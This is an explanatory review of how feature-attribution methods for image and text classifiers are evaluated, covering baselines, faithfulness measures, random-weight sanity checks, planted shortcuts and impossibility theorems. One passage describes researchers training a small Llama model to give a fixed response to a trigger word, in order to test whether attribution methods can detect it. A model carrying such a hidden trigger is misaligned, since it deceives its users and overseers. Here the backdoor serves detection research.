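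The choice of replacement also affects which attribution method looks best. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, a standard image classifier, using over 2,000 photographs. They computed deletion scores with several replacements, or baselines, including noise, a single colour, a local average and shuffled pixels. The rankings changed so much between baselines that a researcher could promote a favourite method by choosing the baseline.

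Picard and colleagues show that this happens even in a linear model. Take the earlier example, f = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 10), where the gradient gives (3, 1) and gradient × input gives (3, 10). If the baseline is zero, replacing the first feature lowers f by 3 and replacing the second lowers it by 10. Removing the second feature first gives the lowest deletion score, so gradient × input, which ranks that feature higher, does better. If removing a feature instead means adding noise that lowers it by 0.5 on average, the expected fall in f is 1.5 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second, so the gradient does better.

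Even for a very simple model, the best-scoring method depends on the baseline. A zero baseline generally favours gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, while with added noise the best order for deleting features depends only on the weights. The paper's proof for noise has a sign error. It uses noise between 0 and 1, which raises the features, so the deletion score is lowest when the smallest weights go first, not the largest as the paper states. The stated result does hold for noise that lowers the features.

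Insertion gave much steadier rankings on ResNet50, but Picard and colleagues do not find this reassuring. They used the network's internal representation to measure how far each altered image was from the training data. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far out of distribution, whereas most of the deletion score came from images still fairly close to the training data. Insertion starts from an image that is all baseline, so it favors whichever method brings the image back near the training data in the fewest steps. This may explain why changing the baseline has little effect on insertion's ranking.

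A better baseline would remove information without producing strange images. None of the standard baselines that Picard and colleagues tested did both. Those that erased the evidence more thoroughly pushed the image further out of distribution. Many also weren't neutral, and the network confidently assigned a class to an image containing only the baseline. Filling the gap with realistic content can put the evidence back. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, an image generator will replace the snow with more snow, and the husky score will not fall.

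Picard and colleagues instead generate a separate baseline for each network, an image that brings the activity just before the final layer as close to zero as possible. These baselines gave a better compromise than the standard ones, but the search is not guaranteed to find the best such image. The result is also hard to check by eye, because a grey square that looks empty to a person may still produce activity in the network.

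### Retraining or correcting the model

In 2018 Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed an early response called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The tester uses an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked fraction in each, and trains a new model on the altered images. If the new model is much less accurate, the removed pixels must have carried information that the rest of the image did not. Unfamiliar images no longer explain the drop in accuracy, because the new model was trained on images altered in the same way.

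The objection is that the retrained model is not the one the attribution was meant to explain. In the earlier example, the alarm reads only sensor 1, although the two sensors always agree, so an attribution that gives sensor 1 all the credit is correct. If the tester erases sensor 1 from the records and retrains, the new model will use sensor 2 and be just as accurate, so the correct attribution gets the worst possible ROAR score. An attribution that wrongly credits sensor 2 gets the same score, because a model retrained without sensor 2 can use sensor 1. ROAR therefore measures how much information the data would lose without certain features, which can be worth knowing but does not establish what the original model used. Retraining is also expensive, and it is impossible for someone who can only query a model through a company's interface.

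Sridhar and colleagues offer a much cheaper correction called MCal. It leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts only its logits z, replacing them with

R(z) = Wz + b.

The correction method fits the matrix W and the constants b so that the corrected prediction for an altered input matches the original prediction for the intact one. A model with two classes requires fitting only six numbers, and standard methods find the best solution because the problem is convex. On eight medical datasets covering images, text and tables, the correction often reduced missingness bias more than retraining the model did. It also improved the sufficiency of LIME and SHAP explanations on the brain scans.

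The improvement in sufficiency is weaker evidence than it looks. Sufficiency measures whether the model keeps its original answer after losing most of its input, and MCal trains the model to keep that answer after losing part of its input. Some of the gain would therefore probably appear whichever features the explanation chose. MCal also faces a milder form of the objection to ROAR because, as Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge, the corrected classifier is a different classifier from the original. If a hospital uses the original for diagnosis and the corrected one only for explanations, the explanations describe a model it doesn't rely on for diagnosis. It can avoid this problem by also using the corrected classifier for diagnosis, which did not reduce accuracy in their tests.

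### Attributions built to score well

If the deletion and insertion curves measure faithfulness, the best attribution is the one with the best curves. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) therefore trains attributions to do well on these curves. Its method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to rank pixels using the internal activity of the classifier it explains. Each training step keeps the k top-ranked pixels, with k chosen at random, and replaces the rest with black, a blur or random noise. The second network's reward is the probability that the classifier still assigns to its original answer.

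Møller and colleagues scored each method by its insertion result minus its deletion result, on 1,000 photographs and four image classifiers. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE (an older method that covers random parts of the image) and 0.374 for Integrated Gradients. It came first on three classifiers but fifth on VGG16, 0.139 behind RISE. They suggest that Ra-NEM did worse there because it predicts which pixels matter instead of testing them on the image at hand, so it sometimes picks the wrong area.

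Ra-NEM's developers know that these curves are sensitive to the choice of replacement. They argue that using both curves, several replacements and random values of k prevents the second network from tailoring its rankings to one particular test. They also argue that good curves show that an explanation does what people already want, which is to preserve the prediction with as few features as possible. Ra-NEM still beat RISE and Integrated Gradients when they changed the replacement used in scoring, but this check covered only three methods and used the same three kinds of replacement as training. Picard and colleagues tested 12 methods with 10 baselines and found that rankings by insertion minus deletion still changed with the baseline.

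A high score for Ra-NEM shows that the second network has learned which pixels keep the classifier confident when something else covers the rest of the picture. But *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) shows that the classifier may not have relied on those pixels in the original photograph.

Zhang and McMillan also optimised the insertion curve directly, but separately for each image. On ResNet50, their attributions had an average insertion score of 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best existing method they tested. The maps were scattered fragments that did not resemble any object. When given an all-black image, the same procedure could make convolutional networks report a requested class for 92.8% to 100% of the classes tried. A black image contains no evidence for any class, so the procedure must have created that evidence through the pattern of pixels it replaced.

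They then tested whether the high scores depended on the network's normal way of reaching its answer. Starting from the intact photograph, they ablated channels in a late layer one at a time, replacing each channel's activity with an uninformative value. At each step they chose the channel whose loss most reduced the probability of the predicted class, and they stopped when that probability had fallen by half. With those channels still ablated, they computed the insertion score again and divided it by the original score. If an attribution's score depends on the features that supported the original prediction, much of that score should disappear.

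| Attribution method, on ResNet50 | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Share of insertion score left after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 43% |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 38% |
| Insertion optimised freely | 0.849 | 0.207 | 82% |
| Insertion optimised with internal activity constrained | 0.590 | 0.121 | 42% |

The ordinary methods' insertion scores fell by more than half, roughly matching the ablation's effect on the intact photograph, while those of the freely optimised attributions fell by less than a fifth. Switching off the same number of random channels made almost no difference to any method. Zhang and McMillan conclude that the model reaches the same answer on the optimised images by a different internal route, which they call pathway rerouting. The insertion curve records only the output, so it cannot show this rerouting.

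The last row of the table shows results with a filter that blocks any optimisation step that would push the network's internal activity further from its values on the original photograph. The filter removes most of the extra insertion score, which suggests that rerouting had produced it. The remaining score is still slightly better than those of the existing methods. The same filter cut the success rate on all-black images to about 0.1%.

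These internal checks also have limits. Every step of an insertion test changes the network's internal activity, so the computation always departs somewhat from its original route, and Zhang and McMillan give no threshold at which this makes an attribution unfaithful. Ablation can also put the network into states it would never normally reach. One version of their filter looked normal on the ablation test for VGG16 but succeeded on 95.2% of the all-black images. On a vision transformer, a similar test that masked image patches did not separate the freely optimised attributions from two ordinary methods. Møller and colleagues also tested Ra-NEM with noise, randomised weights and the smallest deletion that changes the prediction, but none of these checks traces the internal route. How much of Ra-NEM's advantage comes from rerouting therefore remains an open question.

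### Different questions or bad measurements?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that most faithfulness measures disagree because they test different claims. They use three choices to describe any measure that probes a fixed model: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the model's response to each, and how to combine the judgements into one number. They fit eight published measures into this scheme, including faithfulness correlation, which replaces random sets of features and checks whether sets with larger total attributions produce larger falls in the model's score.

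| Measure | Comparisons | Judgement of each | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the chosen features | A larger fall in the score is better | None needed |
| Sufficiency | The input with only the chosen features | A smaller fall is better | None needed |
| Infidelity | Inputs changed in ways the tester selects | A smaller squared error is better | Average |
| Insertion | The input with only its top features, at many cut-offs | A higher score is better | Average |
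| Faithfulness correlation | The input with random sets of features replaced | The fall in the score, paired with the total attribution | Correlation |

ROAR falls outside the scheme because it changes the model as well as the input.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that these choices can reverse a verdict. Their example is a model with four on/off features and a score of 20 when all four are on. Turning a feature on never lowers the score. Starting with all four on, switching off just one lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. Infidelity here uses those four changes, while the other two measures use each attribution's top two features.

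| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution scores best on one measure. The first matches the single-feature effects perfectly but ranks last on the other two measures. Feature 1 has a large effect when the other three features are on, but features 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1. The proof shows that reversals are possible but doesn't show how common they are in practice.

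Shanklin and colleagues therefore call faithfulness "incompletely specified". A list of features may mean that the prediction depends on those features, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they are enough to support it, which sufficiency tests. An attribution may also predict how the score will change, which infidelity tests. No measure is the right one until we decide which claim the explanation makes, and that depends on its purpose, as with the reasons on a loan notice.

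Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, which judged some faithfulness measures "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They also cite Azzolin and colleagues, who question whether faithfulness is a sensible goal for some networks that process graphs. DeYoung and colleagues had already called the best way to measure faithfulness "an open question". Shanklin and colleagues reply that a study of reliability takes for granted what the measure is supposed to measure, when that is the point in dispute.

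The alarm example supports Shanklin and colleagues. The explanation that names sensor 1 gets the worst comprehensiveness score and a perfect sufficiency score. Neither score contains an error, so better measurement could not make them agree.

Disagreements caused by a change of baseline are harder to excuse in this way. A researcher who runs deletion with black pixels and then with noise usually means to measure the same thing twice, so if the best method changes, at least one of the results is misleading. Shanklin and colleagues say that the choice of replacement may be part of the claim in some settings and a source of measurement error in others. In the brain scan example, blacking out the irrelevant patches does change the model's answer, but a doctor looking at a heat map wants to know which parts of the scan the model used, and the test measures that incorrectly.

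Pathway rerouting does not fit the scheme, because the scheme allows a measure to use the model only through its scores. Shanklin and colleagues mention a stricter idea of faithfulness, which requires the model's internal computation to run through the explanation, but they treat it as a rival concept rather than another way of specifying the same one. The freely optimised attributions describe the model's behaviour accurately, since the pixels they select do produce the answer under those replacements, but they do not correctly describe the mechanism that produced the answer for the original photograph.

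Critics are right that some uses of these measures are unreliable, but they can only show this after specifying what the explanation claims. Even then, a low score could result from a flaw in the attribution or in the measure. To tell which, a tester needs a model whose reliance on its features is already known.

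## Do explanation methods pass tests whose right answer is known?

A researcher can know in advance what a model relies on in two situations. The first is when the model has random weights. It has learned nothing, so any account of what it has learned is false. The second is when the model was trained on data with a planted feature and the researcher has confirmed that it relies on that feature. Both situations are artificial, but they let researchers check an explanation against a known answer.

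### Scrambling the weights

The best-known tests with random weights come from Adebayo and colleagues. They compute a trained image classifier's saliency map for a photograph, replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the map again. Then they randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain. In another version, they randomise one layer at a time and leave the others trained, to show which layers the map depends on. A map that describes what the network learned should change a great deal when random weights replace trained ones.

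They measure the change in several ways. They compute the rank correlation between the two maps, with and without the signs of the attributions. They also use the structural similarity index, which compares local patterns in two images and is closer to what a person notices.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffle the labels on the training images and train a new network on them. The network can only memorise the answers, so it gets over 95% of the training images right but does no better than guessing on new ones. They compare this network's maps with maps from a network trained on the true labels. If an explanation of a CT scan stayed the same when the training diagnoses were assigned at random, it could not have been about the relationship between scans and diagnoses.

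The gradient and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through the network's ReLU units, barely changed no matter how many layers were randomized. Its maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a model or training data.

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the rank correlation between the absolute values of the original and new maps stayed high. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

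A weighted sum of four pixels shows how this can happen. Suppose the pixels are 0, 0, 1 and 10, with a black baseline. If the weights are 2, −1, 3 and 1, Integrated Gradients gives (0, 0, 3, 10). If they are −1, 2, 1 and −2, it gives (0, 0, 1, −20). Ignoring sign, the two attributions rank the pixels identically, because black pixels always get zero and the brightest pixel usually gets the largest attribution in absolute value. When the signs are kept, the rank correlation is −0.33. The attributions depend on the weights, but a map of their absolute values mostly reproduces the input image.

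Failing these tests is more informative than passing them. A method that coloured pixels at random, using the model's weights as the random seed, would pass the weight test without explaining what the model computes.

### Does the result depend on the photographs?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that even the failures may be misleading. Adebayo and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits, clothing and ordinary scenes, most of which show one object in the middle. A random network may respond to a digit because the rest of the picture is blank, while a trained network responds to it because the digit determines the label. The two networks' maps would then match even if the method described both networks correctly. The task is a confounder because it determines both what the network learns and which images the tester uses.

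Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks on which trained and random networks should attend to different parts of the image. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the network trained on this task, but both pictures for a random network. It also passed when the task was to name a shape drawn next to a digit, or to detect that the bottom half of a digit was missing. The plain gradient did equally well, so these results are no reason to prefer Guided Backpropagation.

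Yona and Greenfeld present example maps rather than similarity scores, although a map is easier to judge by eye when the correct one is known. The maps refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the model. They don't help a user with an ordinary photograph of one bird, whose map will look much the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but they worry that this requirement, when tested carefully, may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

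### Meaning in untrained networks

Some explanations other than saliency maps also look convincing on a random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, first posted in December 2025, takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, a thousand tests on noise produce about 50 false positives.

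The paper repeats the exercise on the language model BERT with every weight randomised. The input is 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. For each layer, the analysis averages the activity over each sentence, splits it into its main directions of variation, and correlates each direction with whether the review was positive or negative. Some correlations are significant at the 5% level. According to the paper, which deliberately omits the correction for multiple tests, these correlations would probably not survive it.

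A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label from a network's internal activity, usually to find out whether the network represents that label. A probe trained on a BERT model with random weights predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences the probe had not seen. This is probably because a random network still gives each word its own fixed vector, so its activity carries information about which words a sentence contains. The probe can learn to associate the vector for "awful" with bad reviews, even though BERT itself has learned nothing about sentiment.

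*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few at a time (32 in most of the paper's experiments). Researchers hope that each pattern, called a latent, stands for one concept. There are too many latents to inspect by hand, so a language model reads passages in which a latent is active and writes a description, such as "words about weddings". The description's score measures how well a language model can use it to tell which of the marked words activated the latent.

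Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The scores differed more in the smallest models, and earlier work on one-layer networks had found that such scores distinguished trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which each word received a new random vector every time it appeared, so that the network's activity held no consistent information about words. The control scored near chance, so the scoring could detect when that information was missing.

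The descriptions of the random networks may be accurate, because many of their latents responded to only one word or a handful of words, which is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. The spread grew in later layers of trained networks, as one would expect if the latents were becoming more abstract, but not in random networks. It is therefore a mistake to treat a high average score as evidence of something the network learned. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing against random networks and measuring abstractness separately.

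### Using random networks as a null hypothesis

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes turning this comparison into a statistical test. Researchers usually compare a probe with guessing. The paper instead compares it with probes on many random copies of the same network. The null hypothesis, the dull possibility that the evidence has to rule out, is that random computation would have produced an equally good explanation. If B is the number of random copies, the p-value is

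p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1).

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21 (about 0.048), just low enough to pass at the 5% level. The test takes fairly little compute because the networks need no retraining.

The paper applies it with 100 random copies to three probing tasks. In each, the trained model's lead over the random copies is smaller than its lead over guessing:

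- **Sentiment in BERT.** Every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from the random copies.
- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Only the middle layers beat the random copies, and by much less than they beat guessing.
- **Locations of places in Pythia.** The random copies kept the trained word vectors, which already held much of the geography. A probe on these vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers improved on the random ones and were clearly ahead by the end.

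On these sentences, the probe gives no evidence that BERT captures more about sentiment than a random network does, although BERT may still have learned something about it. The choice of random network also matters, because randomising everything tests whether training made any difference, while keeping the trained word vectors tests whether the later layers added anything to them.

The paper calls passing such a test "a low bar". Beating random networks rules out only one alternative. A network trained to sort reviews by genre, for example, might learn to represent sentiment but never use it, and a probe would still find it. Several incompatible explanations of the same network can also beat the random networks, as happens with circuits. The test does not show which is correct, because it checks only whether there is something to explain.

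### Planting a shortcut

Testing whether an explanation picks the right feature requires a model that relies on a known feature. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives a procedure for such tests with text classifiers. Disagreements between explanation methods prompted the work. For a film review containing the word "eastwood", one version of the gradient ranked that word highest, LIME and gradient × input ranked it lowest, and Integrated Gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspected the model of judging films by the names in them could not have told from these rankings whether it did.

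The procedure starts with the kind of shortcut the developer is worried about. Bastings and colleagues used three, built from invented tokens that do not occur in the original data:

- a single token that determines the label
- a token that determines the label only when a second token is also present
- a pair of tokens whose order determines the label.

The researchers copied some of the original texts, inserted the shortcut tokens at random positions, and set each label to match the shortcut. These examples made the dataset 20% larger. For the shortcuts with two tokens, they also scattered single tokens through ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the model could not treat every text with a strange token as a special case.

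Next they checked that the models had learned to use the shortcut. On new texts that all contained it, the models averaged over 99.9% accuracy. Models trained only on the original data got 50% on the same texts, which is chance, so nothing else in those texts predicted the label. Accuracy on the ordinary test sets fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so the shortcut had not replaced everything else the models had learned.

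They tested the attributions only after that. Precision is the share of the top k tokens that belong to the shortcut, where k is the shortcut's length. For a two-token shortcut, an attribution that puts only one of the two tokens in its top two has a precision of 0.5. Mean rank is how far down the list you have to go to find all the shortcut's tokens.

The right answer is less certain when the shortcut agrees with the rest of the review, because the model may then have two sufficient reasons for its prediction. Bastings and colleagues therefore also tested texts in which the shortcut contradicted the original label, and got very similar results.

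Some of the most popular configurations did badly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that earlier work had dismissed as too simple did remarkably well on BERT. The study tested six configurations of the gradient and eight of Integrated Gradients, which differed in details such as the baseline, or whether the score was a probability or a logit. These details could have a large effect on the results, so a finding that Integrated Gradients works may hold for one configuration and not for another.

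In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) planted a shortcut in a small Llama model by training it to give one fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. One of their two versions responded to the trigger more reliably but was worse at other tasks. The table gives the share of the attribution that fell on the trigger word.

| Method | More reliable version | Less reliable version |
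|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1.000 | 0.078 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 0.669 | 0.057 |
| LIME | 0.367 | 0.018 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.135 | 0.013 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.040 | −0.006 |

Occlusion suits this test because it removes the one word that matters. If there were two trigger words, either of them sufficient, it would give both a score of zero. Integrated Gradients suits the test less well, because its straight line passes through points halfway between one word and another, which no real text contains. The methods rank in the same order in both columns, but every score in the second is close to zero. That may be because the methods failed, or because the less reliable model depended less on the trigger. Bastings and colleagues check the model's accuracy before scoring any attributions in order to settle that question.

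### Varying how much the model relies on the shortcut

In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) planted a shortcut in different amounts to test methods that attribute a prediction to concepts, such as smiling or blond hair, instead of pixels. Their own method, also called Hide and Seek, finds images that show a concept, covers the relevant region, and records how much the classifier's output changes. One alternative, TCAV, looks for a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the concept and measures how sensitive the output is to that direction. Another, PCBM, trains a simpler model to imitate the classifier using concepts, then reads off that model's weights.

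They added a coloured block, one colour per class, to between 0% and 100% of the training images and trained a new classifier at each percentage. As the block became more common, the classifiers relied on it more and did worse on images without it. Attributions to real concepts should therefore have shrunk as accuracy on those images fell, giving a correlation close to 1.

| Method | Faces | Objects and scenes |
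|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| TCAV | 0.27 | −0.42 |
| PCBM with ResNet-18 | −0.84 | −0.28 |
| PCBM with CLIP | 0.71 | −0.62 |
| PCBM with SigLIP | 0.66 | −0.63 |

Only Hide and Seek had a strong correlation in the right direction on both datasets. The paper is inconsistent about what it correlated. The text describes accuracy on clean images at four levels of the shortcut, while the table's caption describes the gap between clean and shortcut accuracy at eleven. The reported significance levels are consistent with eleven. The test is also less direct than Bastings and colleagues' because it measures whether the average size of the other attributions falls, not whether a method finds the block. A method could pass while ranking those other concepts in the wrong order.

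### Models with a known formula

A tester can write a network's weights by hand instead of training it. Lee and colleagues did this for several small networks, each built to show one kind of behaviour. In one, some features add the same amount to every class's logit, so they cannot affect the predicted probabilities and should get no credit. DeepLIFT, as implemented in the widely used Captum library, had an average error of 62.9 on this network because the library applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. When Lee and colleagues corrected this, the error fell to zero. On a real model, a user would probably have believed the result or blamed DeepLIFT itself rather than its implementation.

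Another network computes a logical OR of ten inputs. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients matched the correct attributions exactly, while the mean squared error was 0.010 for sampled Shapley values and 0.352 for KernelSHAP. The last two methods estimate the same quantity, so their errors presumably differ because of how they approximate it.

But an OR has no single correct attribution, as the alarm example showed, so whoever designs the test has to choose a definition of importance. Lee and colleagues based theirs on setting inputs to a baseline, usually zero, so methods based on a different definition score lower.

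*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, September 2026) presents a benchmark built from silhouettes of computer-drawn birds, whose class depends on the shapes of parts such as the beak, wings and tail. The true importance of a part is the fall in the classifier's score when that part is removed. The main objection to removal-based measures is that removing something can produce an input unlike the training data. The benchmark avoids this by including birds with missing parts in the training images. It also includes time series made from the outlines and a separate table with three numerical features.

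They compared each explanation with the answer key using a measure of overlap, on which 1 is perfect.

| Method | Bird silhouettes | Table |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.560 |

The gradient does very well in the table, but the correct answer there is defined as the change in the score when a feature falls by one hundredth of its range, which is almost the definition of a gradient. Integrated Gradients measures the effect of moving the feature all the way from zero to its current value, so much of its apparent error may come from measuring a different quantity.

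For the silhouettes, the answer key is built by removing whole parts, and no method did well. The ranking also depended on how Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compared the maps. A second measure, which checks whether important pixels outrank randomly chosen ones, gave LIME 0.932 and the gradient 0.500, which is chance. LIME's superpixels separate the bird from the blank background, so LIME found the bird but not which parts of it mattered. On the time series, RISE did best, with an overlap of 0.522, while KernelSHAP, which treated each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature, scored 0.007.

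### Testing the measures themselves

Tests with known answers can also reveal bad measures of faithfulness. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) pasted circles, squares and triangles onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Every shape appeared on the same range of backgrounds, so classifiers could not use the background to tell the shapes apart. The classifiers reached about 99% accuracy on scenes they had not seen. The researchers then ran ten attribution methods on four networks and checked which measures gave high scores to maps that matched the shapes.

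Average Drop, a popular measure related to sufficiency, agreed least with the right answer. It measures how far the model's score falls when the image is multiplied by the map. A map that marks every pixel as fully important gets a perfect result because it leaves the image unchanged. On ordinary photographs, even a map with the value 0.5 almost everywhere did about as well as real explanations. A composite measure that Domeniconi and colleagues designed agreed best on their own dataset, but on the computer-drawn birds it was no better than ROAD, an existing measure that it includes.

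Their answer key also assumes that a model ignores features that do not predict the class, which is why they call crediting the background "definitely an error". But a network can only find the edge of a circle by comparing the pixels on both sides of it, so it may well use some of the background. In Haufe and colleagues' blood pressure example, a good model likewise uses age even though age does not predict the disease. Lee and colleagues ran into this difficulty with shapes on textured backgrounds. Attributions for a convolutional network placed about 95% of their weight on the shape, while those for a vision transformer placed about 70%. The researchers did not build in the transformer's way of recognising shapes, so the other 30% could be an error in the attributions or a correct description of the model.

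### Mechanisms nobody planted

Lee and colleagues and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues both acknowledge the main doubt about all these planted tests, that success may not carry over to features a model learned by itself. Planted features tend to be simple, with a definite location and a strong effect. Bastings and colleagues chose shortcuts made of words because attributions highlight words. They doubt that a person could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlights, and a real model may rely on something much more complex.

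Lee and colleagues found direct evidence that a method's scores may not transfer from one network to another. They tested attributions on a network with handwritten weights and on one trained to behave the same way. In both, some features cancel each other out, as when a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature less reassuring. Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 on the handwritten network and 0.060 on the trained one. They suggest that this is because the handwritten network cancels the features inside a single unit, where the gradient drops to zero, while the trained network spreads the computation over many units. The comparison is not exact, because the trained network copied the behaviour imperfectly, but it suggests that a method's accuracy can depend on how a network computes something as well as on what it computes. Users of a real model do not know how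 it computes its outputs, so they cannot tell which test score applies to it.

Failing such a test is stronger evidence about a method than passing it. If a method misses a single word that demonstrably controls the output, there is little reason to trust it with a subtler pattern of the same kind. If it finds the word, a developer has some reason to use it to look for other words in similar models. Bastings and colleagues intend their procedure for this use. The developer names a suspected type of shortcut, plants an example in their own data, and picks the method that finds it. The procedure works only for the types of shortcut the developer thinks of.

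## What can be concluded from a feature attribution?

An attribution can be free of error and still not answer its user's question. A refused applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, or a developer whether a diagnosis depends on a watermark in the corner of an X-ray. Both questions are about how the score would change if the input changed, and people often infer the answer from an attribution's sign or size. For instance, Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to study the eligibility rules of cancer drug trials, and took values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's result.

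Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that inferences from feature attributions may be no better than guessing. Their main theorem covers Integrated Gradients, SHAP and any other method that shares two properties with them.

### The inference as a test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. The user picks a feature and a range of values around its current one, keeping the other features fixed. For the applicant, the null hypothesis might be that the score rises with income in this range, and the alternative that it falls. For the watermark, the null hypothesis is that the score does not change, and the alternative is that it changes by at least some chosen amount. The user must decide from the attribution whether to reject the null hypothesis.

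Two numbers measure how good a decision rule is:

specificity = the lowest probability of keeping the null hypothesis, over all models for which it is true

sensitivity = the lowest probability of rejecting it, over all models for which the alternative is true.

A perfect rule scores 1 on both. A user who ignores the attribution and rejects at random with probability t has a specificity of 1 − t and a sensitivity of t, which add up to 1. The theorem is that no rule based on these attributions can do better:

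specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

The theorem applies only to methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Linearity means that if the score is a sum of functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. The theorem also requires a baseline that includes values outside the range in question, and a model class that can combine the behaviour in question inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this last condition. The theorem does not apply to linear models because they do not meet it.

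### Same attribution, opposite behaviour

A model with one feature is enough to show the mechanism. If the input is x = 1 and the baseline is 0, completeness alone requires the attribution to be f(1) − f(0). Each model in the table consists of straight lines joining the listed points.

| Points on the model's graph | Attribution | Score near x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (1, 1), (1.2, 1.2) | 1 | Rises |
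| (0, 0), (0.8, 1.2), (1, 1), (1.2, 0.8) | 1 | Falls |
| (0, 0), (0.8, 1), (1, 1), (1.2, 1) | 1 | Does not change |
| (0, 0), (0.8, −0.2), (1, 0), (1.2, 0.2) | 0 | Rises |

The model in the top row is f(x) = x. A user who sees an attribution of 1 cannot tell this model from the one in the second row, whose score falls as x increases near x = 1. If the user rejects "the score rises" with probability t on seeing a 1, they do so for both models. Specificity is then at most 1 − t and sensitivity at most t, so their sum cannot exceed 1.

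A feature can therefore have a positive attribution even if raising it won't raise the score, and a zero attribution even if the score is sensitive to it. The score can rise or fall between 0 and 0.8, a range the user is not asking about, by whatever amount produces a given attribution. With many features, the same construction works for a model that depends on only one of them, because linearity reduces the problem to the one in the table.

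Han and colleagues proved a "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that every explanation fits the model badly in some neighbourhood. Here the explanation fits badly in the neighbourhood the user asked about.

The gradient is correct in all four rows, with values of 1, −1, 0 and 1. Bilodeau and colleagues show that it can be used to reliably answer questions about sufficiently small changes. How small depends on the model and can't be determined from the gradient. In the second row, the gradient at x = 1 suggests that lowering x to 0.5 would raise the score to 1.5, but the score actually falls to 0.75.

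### Do trained models behave this badly?

Specificity and sensitivity, as defined here, depend on the worst model in the class, and training might rarely produce such a model. Bilodeau and colleagues respond to this objection with a result about averages and a set of experiments.

The average-case result concerns curves of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from the standard normal distribution. Take n = 2 and a baseline that is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. The attribution is 0.36a − 1, while the slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens 31% of the time. In general, according to the paper, the attribution has the wrong sign for 25% to 50% of the curves.

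That range holds only if the baseline averages zero, a condition the paper omits when it states the result. If the baseline is always 0.8, the signs disagree only about 2% of the time. The curves also come from a convenient family rather than a sample of trained models. So the result shows that failures need not be rare, but it doesn't show how common they are in practice.

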